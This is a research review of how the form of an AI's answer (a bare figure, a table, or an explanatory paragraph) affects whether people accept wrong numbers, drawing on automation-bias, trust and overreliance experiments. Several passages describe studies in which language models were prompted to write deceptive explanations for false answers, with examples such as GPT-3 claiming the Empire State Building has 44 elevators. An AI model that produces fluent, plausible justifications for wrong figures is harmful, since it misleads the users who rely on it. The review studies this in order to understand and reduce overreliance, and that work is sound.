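# How the form of an explanation affects acceptance of numbers stated by AI

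## The question and how acceptance of a number is measured

People ask AI systems for prices, rates, totals and measurements, and some of the figures they get are wrong. The answer can be a number alone, a table or chart, or a paragraph that states the number and gives reasons for it. Psychologists have studied how people decide whether to accept a machine's output since at least the 1990s, and some of that work is relevant to whether the form of the output matters.

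Take an invented case. The average rent for a two-room flat in some town was €1,140 a month in 2025, and a chatbot puts it at €1,380. It might give the bare figure, "€1,380". It might give a small table:

| Year | Average monthly rent |
|---|---|
| 2023 | €1,190 |
| 2024 | €1,270 |
| 2025 | €1,380 |

The AI might instead write a paragraph: "Average rent reached €1,380 in 2025. The university took in more students than the town had rooms for, and landlords passed higher heating and insurance costs on to new tenants, so rents rose faster than the year before."

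The stated rent is €240 too high every time. The table adds two more figures and a trend, which may be just as wrong. The paragraph adds sensible-sounding causes, but they would fit a rent of €1,140 or €1,600 equally well, so a reader can't use them to find the error.

Does a paragraph of explanation make people more likely to accept a false figure? One view is that it does, because prose that reads easily can make a claim feel true whether or not it is. Another is that numbers and charts are persuasive without any prose. A third is that the form matters less than how much time, effort and skill a reader needs to check the figure.

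In this report, a numerical claim is a statement whose truth depends on a figure. An explanation is any text or graphics presented to support an answer, whether or not it reflects how the system reached that answer. A raw data display is a table, chart or list of figures without prose that interprets it.

### Automation bias

The worry that people follow machines too readily predates chatbots and comes largely from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They described what they called automation bias, in which people treat an automated cue as a shortcut and stop looking for evidence themselves. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking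 it, or despite contradictory information.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a monitoring aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when the pointers on their gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students also had the aid, a corner of the screen that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did.

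The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, and students without it missed 0.18. These averages equal 41% and 3%, the rates Aviation Today (2000) reported for the study. (Skitka's report also says the aided students were 65% accurate on these events, but its average of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) On six other occasions, the aid displayed a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, about 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. This commission error rate has no comparison group because students without the aid received no directives.

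On average, students who had the aid still handled more events correctly, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, training people to verify every directive, and displaying the word "Verify" next to each directive on the screen. None of these significantly affected omission errors.

The claims in these experiments were not numerical. The aid announced that a pointer had entered a red zone or that the aircraft had reached a marker, and the students were busy steering, unlike a person reading about rents. The students followed false directives about two times in three, even though the correct information was on the same screen and they knew it was reliable. These commission errors are the same kind of error as accepting a wrong AI answer, which researchers call overreliance. The directives were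 short prompts without reasons, so people can accept a good deal without any explanation.

### Acceptance rate and discrimination

To find out what an explanation adds, an experimenter has to show people right answers as well as wrong ones and count the two separately. The acceptance rate is the share of AI answers that people adopt or judge correct:

acceptance rate for right answers = right answers accepted / right answers shown

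acceptance rate for wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 100 points.

Suppose, to invent another case, that people see 50 right and 50 wrong figures from an AI system, either bare or with an explanation.

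| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Acceptance rates | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 30 | 25 | 60% and 50% | 10 points |
| Explained | 40 | 35 | 80% and 70% | 10 points |

The explanations raise the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect numbers by 20 points each, so the gap between the two rates doesn't change. People accept more numbers but are no better at telling which ones are correct.

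Looking at accuracy alone can make higher acceptance seem like better error detection. When the AI gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, people make the correct decision 55% of the time with both bare and explained answers. If the AI is instead right three times in four and the acceptance rates stay the same, correct decisions rise from 57.5% with bare answers to 67.5% with explained ones. People are no better at spotting errors in this case; they make more correct decisions because they accept more answers from a system that is usually right.

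A real experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) came close to this pattern. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 generated the advice, which judged the asking price but did not give a number of its own. Three automotive experts set the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw the advice with a written explanation. Participants accepted right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They accepted wrong advice 60.0% of the time without explanations and 62.3% with them. Discrimination therefore rose from 9.9 points to 12.3, but the researchers could not detect any difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice.

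Some participants also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. Seeing these raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. This result is even closer to that of the invented table.

Explanations nevertheless increased "appropriate reliance", the outcome Mishra and colleagues had preregistered. They defined it as the share of correct decisions, and they note that this share rises whenever people agree more with a mostly correct adviser. The 2.4-point gain in discrimination doesn't rule out a modest improvement, because the advice was wrong on only a quarter of each person's 16 listings, which may have been too few to detect one.

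In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) also measured responses to right and wrong figures separately. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked whether a value given with each table was correct. A sentence attributed the value to an AI, although the researchers had written the values by hand. Their "undercorrection" rate is the acceptance rate for wrong values, and their "overcorrection" rate is the share of right values that people rejected.

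Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, eight of which reported an "agreement fraction", the share of all decisions in which the person agrees with the AI. In the invented example, the agreement fraction rises from 55% to 75%. That rise could be good or bad, because the measure doesn't separate agreement with correct AI answers from agreement with incorrect ones. The "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the advice, has the same problem.

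An acceptance rate also counts people who already agreed with the AI. A tenant who already believed that rents were around €1,380 will accept the chatbot's figure without being influenced by it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. The researchers could then count how often people who started out wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. This procedure is less realistic, because few people write down a guess before they ask a chatbot. Random assignment deals with part of the problem without requiring a first guess. If chance decides who sees the bare figure and who sees the explanatory paragraph, prior agreement should be about equal in both groups, so a difference in acceptance still reflects the form of the explanation.

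### Weight of advice

With numbers, people need not choose between yes and no. They can move part of the way. Of the common measures of reliance, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), only weight of advice extends to numerical estimates. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) writes it as a ratio of two distances, how far the person moved and how far away the advice was:

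weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a person first guesses 40, sees advice of 100 and settles on 70, the weight is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

The ratio is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes in the final answer change it a lot. Someone who guesses 98, sees 100 and ends on 103 gets a weight of 2.5. The ratio is negative when people move away from the advice. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which had people make numerical forecasts, left out cases where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast and limited the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.38 and 0.41 for two kinds of AI adviser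 and 0.44 for a human expert. Other cut-offs could give somewhat different averages.

Even a well-behaved weight doesn't show whether the person should have followed the advice. The person who went from 40 to 70 on advice of 100 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the true value is. If the true value is 100, they moved too little. If it is 40, their initial estimate was right and they should not have moved. If it is 70, their final estimate is exactly right, although the advice was off by 30. To assess overreliance, a researcher also needs the true value, and has to either report the weight separately for good and bad advice or check whether the final estimate was closer to the truth than the initial one. An explanation that raised the weight equally for accurate and inaccurate advice would, like the invented table, make people move more without improving their judgement about when to move.

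### Reported trust and observed choices

A simpler method than counting is to ask people how much they trust the system, usually by having them rate a statement on a scale. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Aviation research had already found that what pilots say about trusting a message can differ from what they do. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. During their preparation, the pilots had heard a reminder that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not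 enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The students in Skitka's experiment underrated their aid but still obeyed most of its false directives. They guessed that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true rate was 94%. Students who thought the aid gave more false directives did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44).

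*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest case for numerical claims. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a stated percentage of the nutrients, and a simulated AI gave them recommendations. Those who saw explanations rated their trust at 3.56 on a five-point scale, against 3.17 for those who saw recommendations alone. Explanations also raised the share of correct decisions from 68% to 74%, so in this comparison higher trust went with better decisions.

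In one study, trust ratings would have led a designer to choose the worse of two explanations. One explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals. People trusted the list more (3.68 against 3.44). When the AI was wrong, though, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the similar meals. The question had two possible answers, so everyone who answered incorrectly had accepted the AI's wrong recommendation. People therefore accepted 52% of wrong recommendations with the list and 37% with the similar meals. For right recommendations, the rates were 81% and 78%. Discrimination, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, was 29 points with the list and 41 with the similar meals.

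People can also rely on a system they distrust. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI systems, partly because the systems were weak at mathematics, yet they relied on them heavily. A study of this kind can't measure how common the pattern is.

Studies with larger samples do find some connection between reported trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment not specifically about numbers, people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation of 0.425 leaves over 80% of the variation in following unexplained. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure. When trust is measured may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that a general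 propensity to trust had failed to predict reliance in earlier work, and proposes that trust reported just after the previous decision would predict it better.

Asking people what they would do is only a partial remedy. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice, measured reliance as a stated intention and lists this as its first limitation. The pilots' answers about the engine show how far stated intentions can differ from actions.

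The best evidence in favour of questionnaires comes from Beck and colleagues. About 1,200 of their participants completed a survey on attitudes to AI at least a week before they saw any emissions tables, and those with more favourable attitudes later accepted more wrong figures. The survey score describes the person and can help predict who will accept an error. A trust rating given after an explanation is partly a reaction to that explanation, and in the meal experiment people gave higher ratings to the version that left more errors uncorrected.

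## The case that fluent explanations make wrong answers believable

Chatbots rarely give an answer without an explanation. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT factual questions without special instructions. The responses generally gave an answer and then supporting details, and ran from 48 to 213 words. The researchers attribute this to training, because developers tune models on human ratings and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A tenant who asks a chatbot about rents will therefore usually get an explanation along with the number.

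People who are guessing often hedge or stumble, so listeners have some reason to treat a good explanation as a sign of a good answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that a language model writes equally smooth reasoning whether it is right or wrong. If readers judge a model's answers as they would a person's, every explanation makes its answer more credible, even when the answer is wrong.

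Kim and colleagues have some evidence that readers can't tell the difference. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well an AI's response justified its answer. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. (The researchers got the wrong ones by asking ChatGPT why the incorrect answer was correct, and judged them similar to what it writes unprompted.)

### Why a paragraph might persuade

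People tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz, in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

There is weaker evidence that the grammar and vocabulary that make an AI's paragraph easy to read also make it persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, scored the reading ease of false explanations that a model had written about 28 news headlines. When the AI called a true headline false, belief in the headline was slightly lower if the explanation was easier to read (p = 0.05). When it called a false headline true, reading ease made no detectable difference (p =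 0.88). The researchers ran this analysis after the main experiment, so it is weak evidence either way.

A causal story can also make an outcome seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake supplied a cause, which made the flood easier to imagine. The university and the heating bills in the invented rent paragraph could work the same way.

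Even an empty explanation may persuade people. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked people at a university copying machine to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When they added "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed, about as many as for "because I'm in a rush" (94%). Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), a laboratory study of 30 people using a prototype that recommended meals. Participants gave similar trust ratings for empty and real explanations.

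These findings have limits. When Langer's experimenters had 20 pages to copy, 24% of people agreed with or without the empty reason, while 42% agreed when told the experimenter was in a rush. People apparently considered the reason once the favour inconvenienced them. The meal study measured trust, which can differ from what people do, as the studies of pilots and students showed. Danry and colleagues also found that the content of a reason matters. False explanations for false headlines produced belief 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale when their conclusion didn't follow from what they stated than when it did.

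The last mechanism is that people can read an explanation instead of thinking about the question themselves, as they would have to do to form a view of a bare answer. Kim and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this when they timed their participants. Explanations added about two seconds to the average time spent on a question when the AI was right and ten seconds when it was wrong, but they had no significant effect on time. One explanation, about the population of Brazil, is more than 80 words long and takes around 20 seconds to read. People must have skimmed, or spent less time thinking about the question themselves, or both.

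In a preliminary study by the same researchers, sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One of them asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size and got the wrong answer. The participant accepted it at first and found the mistake only after checking sources. Checking each doubling would not have revealed the mistake, because the error was in the board size.

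### Experiments with and without explanations

Before chatbots became common, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as they were gave recommendations, with or without explanations. The recommendations helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. None of these judgements was numerical, and many of the explanations were highlighted words in a review rather than fluent prose like a chatbot's.

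Kim and colleagues tested explanations written in the kind of prose people now get from AI. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
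|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so people's hunches tended to be wrong.

Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them, which supports the worry about fluent prose. But without sources, they raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points, so the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers widened. With sources, the gap narrowed by about two points. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the effects of explanations on agreement with right and wrong answers, so their experiment shows that explanations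 raised acceptance but gives no good evidence that they made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of explanations after people accepted a wrong answer may matter more. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised these people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A follow-up question is one of the few chances a chatbot user has to discover an error.

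A minority of the questions were numerical, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The published acceptance rates combine these with questions about animals and other topics.

Danry and colleagues studied deliberate deception. They recruited about 1,200 Americans. Roughly half judged news headlines, and the others judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. Around half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, so people saw only GPT-3's better ones.

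Their regression implies these average ratings for the headlines, none of which turned on a figure:

| Headline and AI verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI says false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| True headline, AI says true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| False headline, AI says true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI says false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Explanations moved the ratings 0.25 points in the wrong direction when the AI was wrong, and 0.07 and 0.15 points in the right direction when it was right. When wrong verdicts came without explanations, people still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones (2.61 against 2.39), but when the verdicts were explained, they believed the false ones more. These are ratings, not acceptance rates, but as far as they can be compared, discrimination fell. The regression doesn't test whether explanations increased the influence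 of wrong verdicts significantly more than that of right ones.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. This claim is based on how much people changed their ratings, which is limited by what they already believed. Someone who already doubts a false headline can change their rating only a little when the AI agrees with them, but much more when it disagrees. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being better arguments.

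Neither a habit of reflection nor self-reported knowledge did much to protect people from wrong answers that came with explanations. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were about as likely as everyone else to be swayed by a wrong verdict when the AI explained it. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more inclined to believe a false headline when the AI gave reasons for calling it true.

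### What happens when the AI is usually right

Real systems are right more than half the time, and Khanna and colleagues tested advice with a more realistic accuracy. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each and asked which of five drugs to prescribe. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more for accurate answers. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had been right 61.7% of the time on a test beforehand. The students were choosing a drug rather than judging a number, but the explanations did quote laboratory values such as cholesterol levels.

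Students who saw explanations put 6.3 points more on the correct drug than students who didn't when the AI's advice was right, and 4.9 points fewer when it was wrong. The wrong drug that the AI recommended may have gained more than those 4.9 points, since students could also have moved points to it from the other three drugs.

The explanations helped on average, by about 3.3 points when the two effects are weighted by how often the AI was right. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve decisions on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. A regulator who looked only at average accuracy would approve of them, even though they would leave patients worse off in the cases where the AI was wrong.

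Khanna and colleagues describe the mechanism with a modified form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the probability a student first gives to the recommended drug, and a the accuracy of the AI. With five options, and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the updated probability is:

p × a × w / [p × a × w + (1 − p) × (1 − a) / 4]

The factor w measures how strongly the explanation sways the student. It equals 1 when there is no explanation, and it grows with how good the explanation seems and how susceptible the student is. Suppose a student thinks the recommended drug has a 30% chance of being correct and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time. Without an explanation, the formula raises that chance to 82%. With an explanation whose w is 2, it rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the AI is right or wrong in this case,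 which is the complaint against fluent prose.

The researchers also used the students' answers to estimate how accurate students seemed to think the AI was. With explanations, students updated as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are too high, but the second is lower, so students still had some sense of which advice to doubt.

Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations made students less able to tell right advice from wrong. They measured the distance between each student's first and second set of probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. Explanations increased this distance by 0.030 for right advice and by 0.084 for wrong advice. This is the most direct evidence for their claim in the experiment, but it has the same weakness as Danry's comparison. Wrong advice more often contradicts what a student already thinks, so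 the student has more room to move toward it.

An explanation can raise acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones even when it is equally persuasive for both, because acceptance of right answers may already be near 100%. Suppose, hypothetically, that without explanations people accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, or odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If an explanation doubles the odds in both cases, acceptance rises to about 95% for right answers and 75% for wrong ones, and discrimination, the gap between the two, drops from 30 points to about 20. People who look less discerning after reading explanations may therefore be judging as well as before, although they still accept more errors.

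Telling students about the AI's uncertainty didn't help. Some saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explaining it lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students in doubt, and that the explanation then resolved the doubt in favor of the wrong answer.

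### Persuasive writing and expert readers

If good prose makes people accept an answer, more persuasive prose should make them accept it more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. In the income task, the AI predicted only whether the person's income was above or below the threshold, and never stated an income.

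Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did, and more persuasive wording added nothing. The mildly persuasive style came close to a significant effect, and the extreme style had a smaller one. Participants may have found the extreme version's exaggerated and manipulative language overdone, or they may have grown wary because they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

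Accuracy didn't change in any group. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. They found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which suggests that participants became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Every group also saw a table of the underlying facts, so the explanation may have had less influence than it would on a reader with nothing else to go on.

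Medical studies suggest that the effect of explanations depends on expertise. A *Nature Medicine* study published in August 2026 had nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, diagnose skin conditions from images. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department at Columbia University, laypeople's accuracy with written explanations rose about 13% when the AI was right and fell about 21% when it was wrong, the largest changes for any kind of assistance in the study. Some participants received a prediction without an explanation (DHInsights, 2026), but it's unclear from Columbia's account whether the percentages compare explanations with that bare prediction or with no AI help at all, so they can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

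The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, thinks experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

Khanna's results don't fit neatly with this. Among the medical students, those with high competence and appropriate uncertainty lost the most, 12.4 points, from wrong advice that came with an explanation. Textbook knowledge may not protect people as clinical experience does, or the subgroup result may be a fluke, since it comes from an exploratory analysis. In another trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy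 and correct ones did not significantly improve it over a control group without explanations.

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI's help, and when its diagnosis was wrong, correct explanations led them to agree with it. None of these judgements was numerical.

### Whether the effect carries over to figures

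The trivia half of Danry's experiment comes closest to a direct test. About ten of its 28 statements depended on a number, such as whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators or how many points the letter K scores in Scrabble. On the trivia statements, the explanations had no detectable effect on belief beyond the effect of the AI's verdict. When the AI called a false statement true, the explanation added an estimated 0.01 points to belief (p = 0.94). When it called a true statement false, the estimated effect was in the same direction as for headlines but could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

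Bare wrong verdicts, however, raised belief in false trivia statements by 1.19 points, compared with 0.71 for false headlines. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little at stake in trivia and don't need a reason to believe it. Someone who asks for an average rent may also have no strong prior opinion and no obvious reason to doubt the answer, although the answer matters more to a tenant. The trivia results pool numerical and other statements, so they don't show whether the effect holds for numbers alone.

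The explanations also look different when the subject is a number. To argue that the Empire State Building doesn't have more than 70 elevators, GPT-3 wrote that it has only 44. To argue that the Great Wall of China is shorter than the distance from London to Beijing, it put the wall at around 4,000 kilometres and the distance at 4,334, while the honest explanation gave 21,000 and 8,100. Both arguments offer more figures rather than a causal story, and the reader has no better way to judge those figures than the original claim.

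Causal stories also give limited support to figures, because they usually explain the direction of a change and seldom its size. The causes in the rent paragraph support a rise, but not €1,380 in particular. The story makes the figure more believable only if readers who are confident in the rise become more confident in the amount too. This may well happen, but none of these experiments tested it. Ease of reading doesn't have this limitation, because a smooth sentence is just as easy to read with any number in it.

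Numbers in an explanation can also reveal that it is wrong. Three of Kim's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, two of them with numbers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictory explanations weren't randomly assigned to questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

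Seven in ten is still a lot of people to accept an answer that its own explanation shows to be wrong. Some participants did the division, though, and one pointed out that the true share was closer to 50%. The explanation gave them the numbers they needed to do this, which the bare answer "yes" would not have done.

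## The case that bare numbers and charts persuade on their own

Kim's participants accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation. An experiment that compares explained answers with bare ones measures only the difference in acceptance. It can therefore make bare answers look harmless even when people accept most of them.

If figures persuade without any prose, the small table of rents is not a neutral baseline for judging the paragraph's effect. People may assume that a number was measured, or that a chart means someone did research. The evidence comes from work on AI and older work on calculators and charts.

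### False results from a calculator

The plainest demonstration uses a calculator rather than AI, and its answers contain no prose. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) told students they were testing a tutoring program and gave them six maths problems with an on-screen calculator. For half of the 240 students in Study 1, the researchers programmed the calculator to add 15% to the results of two problems. These students saw 60 instead of 52 when they subtracted 1942 from 1994, and 648 instead of 563.83 when they divided 6,766 by 12.

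The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or replaced the answer on the screen with the right one. By this measure, 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction were suspicious, as were 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. The subtraction isn't hard to check. Since 4 minus 2 is 2, the answer can't end in 0. When the program invited comments at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned any suspicion.

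A student who retyped the calculation, got the same false result and entered it still counted as suspicious. The acceptance rates for the false results were therefore probably at least 79% and 93%. Some students did notice the errors, though, since with a working calculator fewer than 2% retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division.

For Study 2, LaCour and colleagues wanted errors that more people would notice. In pilot tests, they tried adding 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% to the calculator's answers. Only the largest error made many more people suspicious, so they used that one. They also added two problems with a different kind of error. The calculator gave the answer for −9 × −7 the wrong sign, and it added 3 to the answer for 0.5 × 0.9, although the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't be above 1. Study 3 repeated this design but offered the best performers a chance to win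 a $5 gift card.

| Problem | Right answer | Suspicious in Study 1 | Suspicious in Study 2 | Suspicious in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | not used | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | not used | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

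(For the first two counts in Study 3, the paper prints 52% and 38%, which don't match the counts. The percentages here come from the counts.)

Even when the calculator more than doubled the result of the division, at least 70% of the students who used it showed no suspicion. The gift cards didn't make students more suspicious. Students in Study 3 did better on separate maths questions than those in the earlier studies, which suggests they were trying harder, but they were no more suspicious than students in Study 2.

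The wording of the problem did affect students' suspicion in two of the three studies. Some students saw the subtraction as a bare sum, while others had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. In Study 1, where the calculator gave 60, the wording had no detectable effect, perhaps because 60 is a plausible age for a grandmother. In Studies 2 and 3, where the calculator gave 114, students with the concrete wording were much more suspicious. In Study 2, the concrete wording multiplied the odds of suspicion on the two problems by about eight. Students who saw bare sums had no age to make 114 look implausible, and when LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies, they found that the larger error had no significant effect on these students.

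Numeracy, measured with 28 questions, also helped. Each additional right answer was associated with 13% to 27% higher odds of suspicion on the subtraction and division problems, depending on the study. More numerate students were about as likely as the others to use the calculator, but they noticed more of its errors. Students who became suspicious did not use the calculator detectably less on later problems.

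This finding may not fully carry over to AI. Calculators almost never make arithmetic errors, so a student who sees an odd result has more reason to doubt their own typing than the machine. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes and might be warier of them. The experiment also had no group that saw an explanation with the false result, so it can't show whether one would have increased acceptance. On the division problem in Study 1, acceptance was already too high to increase much.

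### Numbers that viewers could not interpret

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment on AI in which viewers watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers, whose meaning the viewers didn't know.

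The numbers were Q-values, which are estimates of how good each available action is. A system that learns by trial and error uses them to choose what to do next. The researchers didn't tell viewers what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action. Even a viewer who knew this would have learned only that the robot rated one action above another, not why.

Viewers trusted the numbers more than they had reason to, whether or not they had a background in AI. Those with a background rated the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand. Some associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later to work out what the robot would do. Viewers without a background couldn't understand the numbers and took this as a sign that the robot must be intelligent.

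The researchers had not expected this and had not meant to mislead anyone. But the viewers were giving their impressions of a robot, not deciding whether to accept a numerical claim. They were also impressed by numbers they couldn't understand, so the finding applies poorly to the rent example, where everyone understands €1,380 a month. It is more relevant when an AI system adds technical figures, such as a confidence score, that most users don't know how to interpret.

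### The figures inside a price model

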